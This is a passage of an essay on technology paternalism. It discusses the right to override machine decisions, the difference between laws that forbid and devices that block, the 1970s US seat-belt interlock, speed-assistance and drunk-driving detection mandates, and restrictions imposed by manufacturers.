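Spiekermann and Pallas proposed a general "right for the last word", meaning that people should be able to overrule a machine's decisions and designers should think very carefully before making any exception. Nova, who had met engineers who dismissed exceptions, illustrated why this matters with a system that might call an ambulance because a grandmother hasn't opened her refrigerator for two weeks, when she has gone to visit her grandson.

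They did accept one kind of exception. Kinder and colleagues report their view that controlling technology should limit an action only when it has negative consequences for someone else. On this view, a person who drills without safety glasses and injures himself made his own choice and must bear the consequences. This is close to Mill's harm principle, applied to design. It would give Ines the final say on the test track but not outside a school, where she could hurt others.

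Kinder and colleagues replied that a worker who drills without glasses doesn't bear all the consequences, because the employer may have promised a client to enforce safety rules and an injured worker can sue. This is a fair point, and it explains why a reasonable manager might insist on the glasses. But a contract between two companies cannot by itself take away a worker's right to decide about his own eyes. If it could, any firm could escape the rule by signing such a contract.

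The right to the last word also conflicts with two things people want from proactive devices. They want devices to save their attention, a conflict Spiekermann and Pallas recognized themselves, and they want devices to hold them to their earlier decisions. Ulysses would have drowned if his crew had obeyed his order to untie him, and a gambling block is nearly useless if the gambler can lift it in a moment. People should probably be able to give up the last word, but only for a limited time and for a purpose they have chosen. The device's maker shouldn't be able to give it up for them.

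In March 2026 Martina Kolpondinos, who had spent 15 months with the team building Switzerland's electronic identity, revived the idea in an essay on the website KosmaConnect. Its full title is *Technology Paternalism: AI, Algorithms, Digital Identity, and the Role of Self-Sovereign Identity*. Blockchain Commons' *Technology Paternalism*, a commentary by a supporter of digital identities that people control themselves, summarises her four forms:

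- Design paternalism makes the quick set-up prominent and buries the advanced settings.
- Algorithmic paternalism selects in advance what people see.
- Infrastructural paternalism lets people leave a system but not take their credentials, reputation or contacts with them.
- Protective paternalism presents restrictions as safety measures.

Only the last of these is clearly paternalism. A company that keeps customers by holding on to their contacts may never claim that this is good for them. Blockchain Commons goes too far in calling all four coercion, because a default that takes one tap to change doesn't coerce anybody. In *Kolpondinos (2026) Technology Paternalism*, christophera quotes a more useful remark by Kolpondinos about protective restrictions: "questioning them risks appearing irresponsible." A claim of benefit can therefore make a restriction harder to examine. For example, someone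 who objects to a curfew on her phone may first have to show that she values sleep.

Kolpondinos proposed testing whether people can override the decision, contest it, inspect the reasons for it and leave without losing everything. These tests improve on a simple right to overrule because a driver who couldn't stop an automatic braking manoeuvre could still demand to know why it happened. But these are mostly rights for users, and the stranger who went to Robb's building for a keyboard was not a user and had no account to leave.

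### How people judge such systems

Users may disagree with philosophers about which restrictions are paternalistic. Rochi, Rauschnabel and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Technology paternalism*, developed a questionnaire to measure how paternalistic people find their devices. They extended the definition to require that the action be "claimed to be in the user's interest" and that users be unable to overrule it without losing some of the device's functions.

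Rochi and colleagues ran five studies. They first interviewed 15 people, one of whom felt disregarded when a device made a backup without asking him. They drew on the interviews and earlier research to write 89 statements, which experts and consumers cut to 28. In the fourth study, 280 people in Germany each rated one technology they knew something about, from a smart coffee machine to a self-driving car. Their answers fell into three groups: limits on freedom, the lack of any way to overrule the technology, and the technology's apparent concern for the user's welfare. The researchers kept 16 statements and confirmed the pattern in a fifth study with 323 other people.

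They also compared the answers with how useful and easy to use people thought the technology was. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise together in a perfect straight line, −1 means that one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

| What people perceived | Usefulness (280 people) | Help with tasks (323 people) | Ease of use (323 people) |
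|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on freedom | −0.23 | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| No way to overrule | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| Concern for welfare | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

People who felt restricted tended to have a lower opinion of the technology, while people who thought it was looking after them found it slightly more useful. When Rochi and colleagues combined the three factors into one score for paternalism, these effects partly cancelled out, and the score did not correlate significantly with how useful people found the technology. So users seem to respond separately to the benefit and to the restriction, as the speed-limiter cases suggest they should.

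The correlations are weak, though. Even the one between limits on freedom and ease of use accounts for only about 15% of the variation. People also rated different technologies, so part of the pattern may come from differences between, say, a car and a coffee machine. And one of the welfare statements was that the technology "is allowed to take control" to protect the respondent. People who agree with that have already given a kind of permission, so it isn't surprising that they like the technology more.

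Schweitzer and van den Hende (2016), in *To Be or Not to Be in Thrall to the March of Smart Products*, found in one study that more independent products made people feel disempowered and therefore less willing to adopt them. In another, a design that let people intervene reduced this feeling. The design made people who are usually slow to try new products more willing to adopt one, but didn't have this effect on enthusiasts. Spiekermann, in *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing*, surveyed about 4,000 people about imagined systems, including an intelligent refrigerator and a speed-assistance device. People's feelings about a system strongly affected whether they would use or buy it, and those feelings depended on how much control they thought they would have. Privacy mattered less than some researchers had expected.

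#### Road crews and their employer

Kinder and colleagues spent two years studying a British company that built and maintained roads. Managers there were introducing new tracking systems, which they justified partly on safety grounds. Most of these systems monitored workers without blocking their actions, so the study is better evidence about claims of benefit than about overriding people.

One such system tracked the lorries that spread grit on icy roads. The manager who installed it told drivers that it would help win contracts and that nobody sat watching the data all day. The company later used the data to discipline some drivers for speeding. But after an accident, its data showed that another driver had kept to the limit, and many drivers then came to view the system more favourably. An employee in a control room elsewhere said that drivers now agreed that tracking "protects the guys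 as well". But the crew of a van fitted with a camera told the researchers that they disliked the camera and were convinced that its real purpose was to watch them.

Kinder and colleagues found the claim that the tracking was for the drivers' own good "rather hollow". The company, not the drivers, was liable for damage, and managers had introduced the system without the drivers asking for it. But workers could also appeal to safety. An inspector objected that a planned location button would stop him from noting defects as he drove past places where it was dangerous to stop. His managers replied that more exact locations would reduce the time repair crews spent on the road, though the system was accurate only to within ten metres and might not have helped the crews much. Both sides had a plausible safety argument, but they still disagreed about who should decide how the inspector worked.

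#### What acceptance can prove

If Ines leaves her limiter on for a year, and her silence meets Simmons's conditions, she has probably agreed to it. A designer who ignored that would be rather paternalistic. Silence is weaker evidence of agreement when people know less about the restriction. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* points out that people may not notice restrictions imposed by opaque AI systems. Psychologists call the urge to resist a loss of freedom "reactance", and someone who doesn't know she has lost any freedom won't feel it. A company that receives no complaints about a hidden restriction therefore learns very little about whether its customers agree to it.

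A survey also can't replace each user's consent, because one person can't consent for another. If nine in ten owners welcome a curfew on their phones, the company has a good reason to offer it, but the tenth owner still hasn't agreed to it.

Consent also doesn't always decide whether a restriction is permissible. Many drivers resent limits that protect pedestrians, but their resentment doesn't make those limits wrong. Drivers might gladly consent to a car that protected them in an emergency by swerving towards the cycle lane, but the cyclists would have had no say in it.

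## How being blocked by a device differs from being forbidden by law

A speed limit and a speed limiter can protect the same cyclists and come from the same public decision. But a driver can choose to break the limit and answer for it afterwards, while a limiter with no override removes that choice. If that difference matters morally, some proactive devices may be objectionable even where a law with the same aim would not be.

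### Forbidding and preventing

Suppose a town wants to keep cars out of a street beside a school between eight and nine in the morning. It could put up a sign and fine drivers who ignore it, or it could install steel bollards that rise out of the road at eight. A driver who reaches the sign knows the rule and the possible fine, and can choose whether to obey. She may keep out because she agrees that children should be able to cross safely, or only because she can't spare the money. If there are bollards instead, she has no choice to make because she can't drive through.

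The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised this contrast in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that people's behaviour is subject to law, social norms, prices and what he called architecture, the way the physical world or a piece of software is built. Governments can also use law to change the other three. A government that wants people to wear seat belts can fine those who don't, pay for campaigns that make it embarrassing not to, or subsidise insurers who reward it. It can also require cars that won't start until the driver buckles up. Lessig worried that when a government acts indirectly, people may not realise it is responsible and so don't know whom to blame.

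The British legal theorist Roger Brownsword calls control of this last kind "technological management". One of his examples, which Ződi and Bódig repeat in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (2025), is a golf cart that uses satellite positioning and cannot leave a set path. A club that asks its members to keep off the greens is telling them what they ought to do, but buying these carts only changes what they can do, and Brownsword thinks this is no longer normative guidance. Ződi and Bódig agree that guidance is normative only if people can still disobey it in practice, but they doubt that code will replace law and expect governments to have to balance the two.

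"Practicable" is a matter of degree. A speed bump makes speeding unpleasant, but an ambulance can still cross it. Michael Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, draws the line between making a crime inadvisable and making it impossible. A camera that catches everyone who runs a red light makes running one inadvisable, while a car that brakes by itself at the light makes it impossible.

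Rich, an American law professor, also noticed that the two methods restrain different groups of people. A court may order a convicted drunk driver to fit a lock that tests her breath before the engine starts, and her conviction justifies the order. A government that put the same lock in every new car would restrain millions of people who had done nothing wrong, so it would need another justification.

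### What people lose when they can't disobey

In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), Zittrain thought that people blocked by devices lose something of their character, because everyday choices about whether to give in to temptation are part of what makes us human. If devices prevented every wrong, people could no longer tell whether they were behaving well or merely had no alternative. A driver stopped by bollards, for example, never finds out whether she would have obeyed a sign. Rich adds that societies teach people what is wrong partly by punishing it, which they can't do if devices make the wrong impossible.

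One reply is that the driver's moral education would put the children at risk. Zittrain himself accepted that few people would defend the freedom to commit murder on these grounds. The bollards also leave her many other chances to be considerate, such as driving slowly down the next street. The loss would become serious if physical blocks covered a large part of life, or if they worked on people's minds. A drug that removed the wish to steal, for example, would be much worse than a good lock. According to Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich thought perfect prevention permissible for strict-liability crimes, which don't depend on what the offender intended, but thought it threatened freedom of thought for most other crimes.

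Justified exceptions are a more practical worry. If a father drives past the sign because his son is having an asthma attack, a police officer will probably wave him on, and if the case reached court he could plead necessity. Zittrain, drawing on the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, makes the subtler point that a legal system can threaten everybody with a harsh penalty and then quietly show mercy to someone with a good excuse. The bollards would physically stop the father, leaving no later stage at which anyone could show him mercy.

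Designers can add an override, but people can misuse it. Rich imagined a man who is over the alcohol limit and is the only person available to drive his wife to hospital when she goes into labour. An override would let him drive, but it would also let any drunk driver who felt that his journey was urgent, and drink makes people worse at judging that. Rich considered an override that alerted the police, but they might not reach a drunk driver in time, and a sober driver with a faulty device would face an investigation. He also suggested that having no override might persuade the husband not to drink so close to the birth, but that seems too much to expect when a baby comes three weeks early.

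Breaking a law can also be a way of changing it. Civil rights protesters in the United States sat down in places that excluded black customers, and police arrested them for trespass. Virginia convicted Mildred and Richard Loving of breaking its ban on interracial marriage, and their appeal led the Supreme Court to strike down such bans in 1967. If Virginia could have made these marriages physically impossible, the Lovings would have had no conviction to appeal. Rich didn't think this objection had much force against stopping drunk drivers, since hardly anyone believes that justice requires driving drunk. But legislators considering a physical block are poorly placed to judge whether their own law is unjust, since they presumably think it is fine, as Virginia's did.

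Finally, a device stops people without first hearing them, as a court normally would before punishing them. Rich answered that being stopped isn't a punishment and brings no criminal record, so mistakes are easier to tolerate. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Rich recommended roughly the opposite for alcohol detectors, which he would set slightly below the legal limit so that they stopped a few drivers under the limit rather than let through a few over it.

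That is reasonable if a mistake costs someone a taxi fare. However, even a small error rate produces many mistakes when everybody has the device. Suppose drivers in a large country start their cars 500 million times a day. A detector that wrongly refuses one start in 100,000 would strand 5,000 people daily, and some of them would miss a shift or a dialysis appointment. Nobody could hold a hearing before each refusal. Rich therefore wanted the device to keep a record so that people could seek a remedy afterwards, though he saw that insurers would also want to know who drives after a drink at lunch.

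### What they gain

A bollard blocks every car, whoever is driving. According to Stanford CIS (2010), a centre for internet law, several legal scholars favoured regulation by architecture because they thought it less discriminatory or more effective. Prejudice can affect whom police stop and whom prosecutors charge. Rich gave the example of sobriety checkpoints, which police can place in poor neighbourhoods and which lead to the arrest of only about 1% of the drivers stopped. With a reliable alcohol detector, police would not need to stop the other 99%.

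Prevention also spares the would-be offender from punishment. A driver who can't start her car after drinking at a party doesn't lose her job or go to prison, and her children don't lose her for a year. Anyone she might have killed is also still alive, which no fine or prison sentence could achieve afterwards.

The claim about discretion is weaker than it looks, because somebody still has to set the rule. An official decides that the bollards rise at eight, and if he forgets the school holidays, they will block the street all summer. Treating everyone alike also means treating the father with the asthmatic son the same as a commuter taking a short cut. Devices in new cars aren't universal at first either. Most drivers buy used cars, so a rule about new ones can take well over a decade to reach nearly everybody.

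Zittrain saw some value in the discretion that machines remove. He compared a smoking ban that bar owners enforce with one that relies on smoke detectors wired to a central office. The first needs the cooperation of many people, who can enforce it half-heartedly if they think the law is bad. This discretion protects people from bad laws, but it can also deny them the protection of good ones, as it did when an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted Emmett Till's killers in 1955.

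### The seat-belt interlock

The United States tried to get people to wear seat belts, first with a device that blocked those who didn't and later by law, so its experience is a useful test of these arguments. In the early 1970s only 11% to 14% of Americans wore belts, according to Marist Poll. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, mainly wanted "passive restraints" such as air bags, which protect people without requiring them to do anything.

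The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) explains how the agency ended up with something much more intrusive. From January 1972, new cars without passive restraints had to have a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in the front drove off unbelted. People defeated it by buckling the belt behind them or tying a knot in it. When air bags were delayed, NHTSA required an ignition interlock as a stopgap on all 1974 models, with effect from 15 August 1973. It worked like this:

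1. A sensor in each front seat registered the weight of an occupant.
2. A circuit checked whether that person's belt was fastened. It had to be fastened after the person sat down, so a belt left permanently buckled didn't count.
3. If every occupied front seat passed the check, the starter worked. Otherwise the car would not start.
4. If someone unfastened a belt during the journey, a warning sounded.

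The interlock did increase belt use. The Transportation Research Board reports three comparisons, by year of publication:

| Drivers observed | No reminder | Light and buzzer | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cars (1973) | 23% | 49% and 51% (two versions) | 56% |
| Six urban areas (1975) | 23% | 25% and 28% (1972 and 1973 models) | 59% |
| 19 cities (1976) | no figure | about 28% | about 67% |

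The rental-car study was the only one the board could find that NHTSA had paid for before issuing the rule, and its results should have worried the agency. It found no significant difference between the interlock and a buzzer, and a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. People are less likely to tamper with a rented car, which probably explains why the buzzer worked so well in this study and so badly elsewhere.

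Many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock, and its effect faded. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported that overall belt use was about 20% in an NHTSA survey from later in the decade. Belt use was still higher in cars from the interlock years than in others, although many of their interlocks no longer worked.

After a public outcry, Congress prohibited NHTSA in 1974 from requiring either seat-belt interlocks or continuous buzzers. NHTSA deleted the interlock requirement on 29 October 1974, a little over 14 months after it took effect, according to a letter from the agency. Carmakers could still fit interlocks, but doing so no longer satisfied the safety standard. NHTSA instead required a light and a chime lasting between four and eight seconds. Researchers later watched drivers leave a rental-car terminal at Phoenix airport and found almost no difference in belt use between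 those with the new reminder (13.1%) and those with no reminder (12.8%).

### Why belt laws lasted

When the interlock arrived, no American state required adults to wear a seat belt, and no legislature had yet debated whether to require it. The federal rule applied to carmakers, so the device stopped drivers from doing something legal. This differs from the usual worry about physical blocks, which is that they enforce a law too well.

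States began passing belt laws in 1984, and by 1992 these covered 93% of the population. National belt use had reached 75% by the early 2000s and later rose above 90%. The Transportation Research Board attributes much of the early increase to the laws and to well-publicised enforcement. Use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted and 69% in the others. It was also about six percentage points higher where the fine and court costs totalled at least $30. People could still physically drive without a belt, but far more eventually wore one than had under the interlock.

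There isn't very good evidence that people will accept being told what to do but not being forced. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over policies that forced their behaviour, including belt laws as well as interlocks. Massachusetts voters repealed their state's belt law in 1986, and the state didn't get another until 1994. Belts also became more comfortable, and carmakers lobbied hard for the laws because the government had offered to drop its requirement for automatic protection if enough states passed them.

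Using laws instead of the interlock had some advantages. The laws applied to old cars as well as new ones. States could adopt them one at a time, debate them and reverse their decisions. A police officer could ignore somebody moving a car across a yard, while the interlock restricted that person just as it did someone joining a motorway.

More recent research suggests that details of this kind matter more to people than whether a device blocks them. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. About 80% of participants found a gearshift interlock acceptable, but only 32% favoured one on the ignition. Both stop people from driving off unbelted, but the gearshift version lets them start the engine and warm up the car first. Congress relaxed its ban in 2012, and NHTSA has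 since tested prototypes, which it has also called "seat belt assistance systems", apparently with the public backlash of 1974 in mind.

### Brey's three tests

The interlock is also the main example in Brey's *Ethical Aspects of Behavior Steering Technology* (2006), which is about technology built to make its users act as another party wants. (Brey says that after the repeal, belt use was again mandatory but no longer mechanically forced. In the United States, it was not mandatory until the belt laws came.) A mild case of such technology is the heavy weight on a hotel key, which encourages guests to leave the key at reception. Brey proposed that developers of such technology ask what it does to users' freedom, whether its development was democratic enough, and who is responsible when things go wrong.

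To judge a device's effect on freedom, Brey would weigh its benefits against the liberty it takes away, except that some basic rights should never be given up. He did not think a device's unpopularity settled the matter, since a majority can be wrong about what is unreasonable. The interlock's aim passes this test fairly easily, because fastening a belt takes a few seconds and leaves people free to go wherever they like. Its design does less well, because someone carrying a heavy parcel on the front seat had to buckle it in and the system often failed, so it stopped people who were doing nothing that anyone wanted to prevent. The interlock is also open to the objection that it is paternalistic, because an unbelted driver mostly endangers herself.

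For Brey, democratic input means something like the process of making a new law. Developers should consider alternatives, let people with different interests be heard and explain what the device does in terms non-experts can follow. The interlock did badly on this count, because an agency with the legal power to set car safety standards used that power to change what millions of people did every morning, with very little testing and before the public was convinced that belts were worth wearing. Congress provided the democratic input afterwards.

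Brey's third worry was a "responsibility vacuum", in which nobody can say who is to blame. He had in mind cars that take over the brakes in a skid, where the programmers may be partly responsible for a crash. The interlock raised this problem only slightly, because the driver was in charge as before once the car had started. But suppose a faulty seat sensor kept a woman from driving away from an attacker. The carmaker could blame the government for requiring the device, and the government could blame the carmaker for building it badly. Brey advised settling such questions before anyone uses the technology, which seems right for any device that can block its user.

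Brey doesn't say how much each test counts or how to combine the results into an overall verdict. A device could do well on freedom and badly on democratic input, as the interlock more or less did.

### Two later mandates

#### Speed assistance in Europe

Since July 2024, all new cars in the European Union have been required to have intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit from road signs or a digital map. If the driver exceeds the limit, the car sounds a warning, vibrates, pushes back against her foot or reduces the power, depending on the method the carmaker chose. She can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder. She can also switch it off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car.

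The EU regulation goes further and requires that the system not affect drivers' ability to exceed the speed it prompts. European lawmakers therefore make carmakers install the device but let drivers override it. Speeding is still illegal, so the police and courts still enforce the limit, but the father rushing to hospital can still choose to break it. The override is also needed for a technical reason. Signs can be hidden and maps can be out of date, and a car that suddenly could not go above 30 on a motorway would be dangerous.

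Letting drivers override a speed limiter allows justified exceptions, but it probably also allows some deaths that a limiter without an override would prevent. In a British trial in which about 80 people drove cars with an overridable limiter, Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten (2012) found that it reduced excessive speeding. But drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was perhaps needed most, and those who stood to benefit most were the most likely to do so. Carsten and Fergus Tate had predicted in 2005 that a simple limiter without an override would prevent 20% of injury crashes and 37% of fatal ones if every vehicle in Britain had it, although real drivers might have found ways around it, as they did with the interlock.

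#### Impaired-driver detection in the United States

The American mandate is stricter, at least on paper. In 2021 Congress directed NHTSA to require technology in new cars that would passively detect an impaired driver, or one over the alcohol limit, without a breath tube, and "prevent or limit" the car's operation. NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024 but missed its November 2024 deadline for a final rule. Carmakers get at least two years to comply after a final rule, so as of late 2026 no new car has to have the technology. Opponents call it a "kill switch", but in November 2023 the House of Representatives voted down an attempt to block funding for the mandate.

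Nobody can yet measure what such a rule would do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has estimated that alcohol detection in every car could prevent more than 9,000 deaths a year. Some evidence comes from the breath-testing locks that courts impose on convicted drivers. A 2011 review of 15 studies found that these locks reduced re-arrests for drunk driving by a median of 67% while installed. After the locks were removed, the drivers were re-arrested about as often as others who had never had one. This fits Rich's worry that people don't learn much from being blocked. It also suggests that a permanent block might keep preventing drunk driving that would resume after a temporary one was removed.

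The case for an override is weaker for alcohol detectors than for speed controls in Europe. A speeding driver can usually tell whether she has an emergency, so it makes sense to let her decide. Drink damages the judgement a driver would need to use an override well. But a failed detector could strand a sober driver on an empty road in January, which is why "limit" may be the most useful word in the statute. A car that could still crawl to the nearest house would be much safer for her, and its low speed would make it impractical for a drunk driver to take home.

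### What carries the moral weight

Blocking people doesn't seem to be wrong in itself, since hardly anyone objects to bollards outside a school or to railings that stop people from walking onto a railway line. The interlock's history doesn't support the idea that blocking is wrong in itself either, since people who dislike an ignition interlock will often accept one on the gearshift.

The lack of an override matters more, but its importance depends on how often the device will be wrong, how much harm its errors do before anyone can correct them, and whether the person who wants to override it is in a fit state to decide. A commuter delayed by bollards doesn't need a way to lower them, but an ambulance crew does.

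The public decision usually matters most, especially when a device enforces the rule. Most ways of resisting a bad law begin after somebody has broken it, as when an officer lets the offender go, a jury acquits or a court strikes the law down. If nobody can break the rule, people have to resist before the device is installed or through some procedure for getting it removed. A government that wants to block people should therefore have to meet a higher standard than one that only wants to forbid them something. Brownsword (2016), in *Technological management and the rule of law*, asked whether the traditional requirements of legality can apply to technological management at all. They can at least apply to the decision to use it, which can be public and open to challenge even if each individual block is not.

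A decision made through a proper public process can still be a bad one. Congress had the authority to repeal the interlock requirement, but it also ruled out the long buzzers, and some people surely died as a result. Virginia's marriage law also came from an elected legislature, though many black citizens were excluded from the electorate.

#### When only the manufacturer decided

Some devices impose restrictions that the law does not require. Many printers reject ink cartridges that lack the maker's own chip, and a software update can make a printer reject cartridges that it accepted the day before. Rich left private restrictions out of his analysis, partly because a government can impose its rules on everyone. A company's customers, by contrast, can often buy from another company. Buyers have little to complain about if they chose a cheap printer knowing that the ink was expensive, but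 they never agreed to restrictions that an update added later.

Zittrain foresaw this problem with what he called tethered appliances, devices that their makers can alter after selling them. He thought that people in effect rent such products, even when they have paid for them in full. In 2006, after the satellite company EchoStar infringed a patent held by its rival TiVo, a Texas court ordered it to disable the recording function in nearly all the infringing video recorders its customers already had at home. The order was put on hold during an appeal, but it was technically feasible only because EchoStar had kept control of the recorders. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its customers' Kindle readers without a court order, after discovering that the seller had no right to sell them.

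The law professor David Post replied to Zittrain that adding 500 million locked-down devices to 400 million open computers doesn't make the computers any less open. That is a good answer as long as people can still do the same thing some other way. An AI agent that won't trade securities for its user, for example, hardly restricts her, because she can place the order herself. The answer fails if the locked device is the only practical option, as a car is for many people who live far from a bus stop.

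Private restrictions can also gain the force of law. American copyright law makes it illegal in many cases to break a digital lock, whatever the owner wants to do afterwards. The printer maker Lexmark sued under this law to stop a company selling chips that allowed rival cartridges to work, and lost on appeal in 2004. But when such a claim succeeds, a customer can break the law by bypassing a restriction that no legislature discussed.
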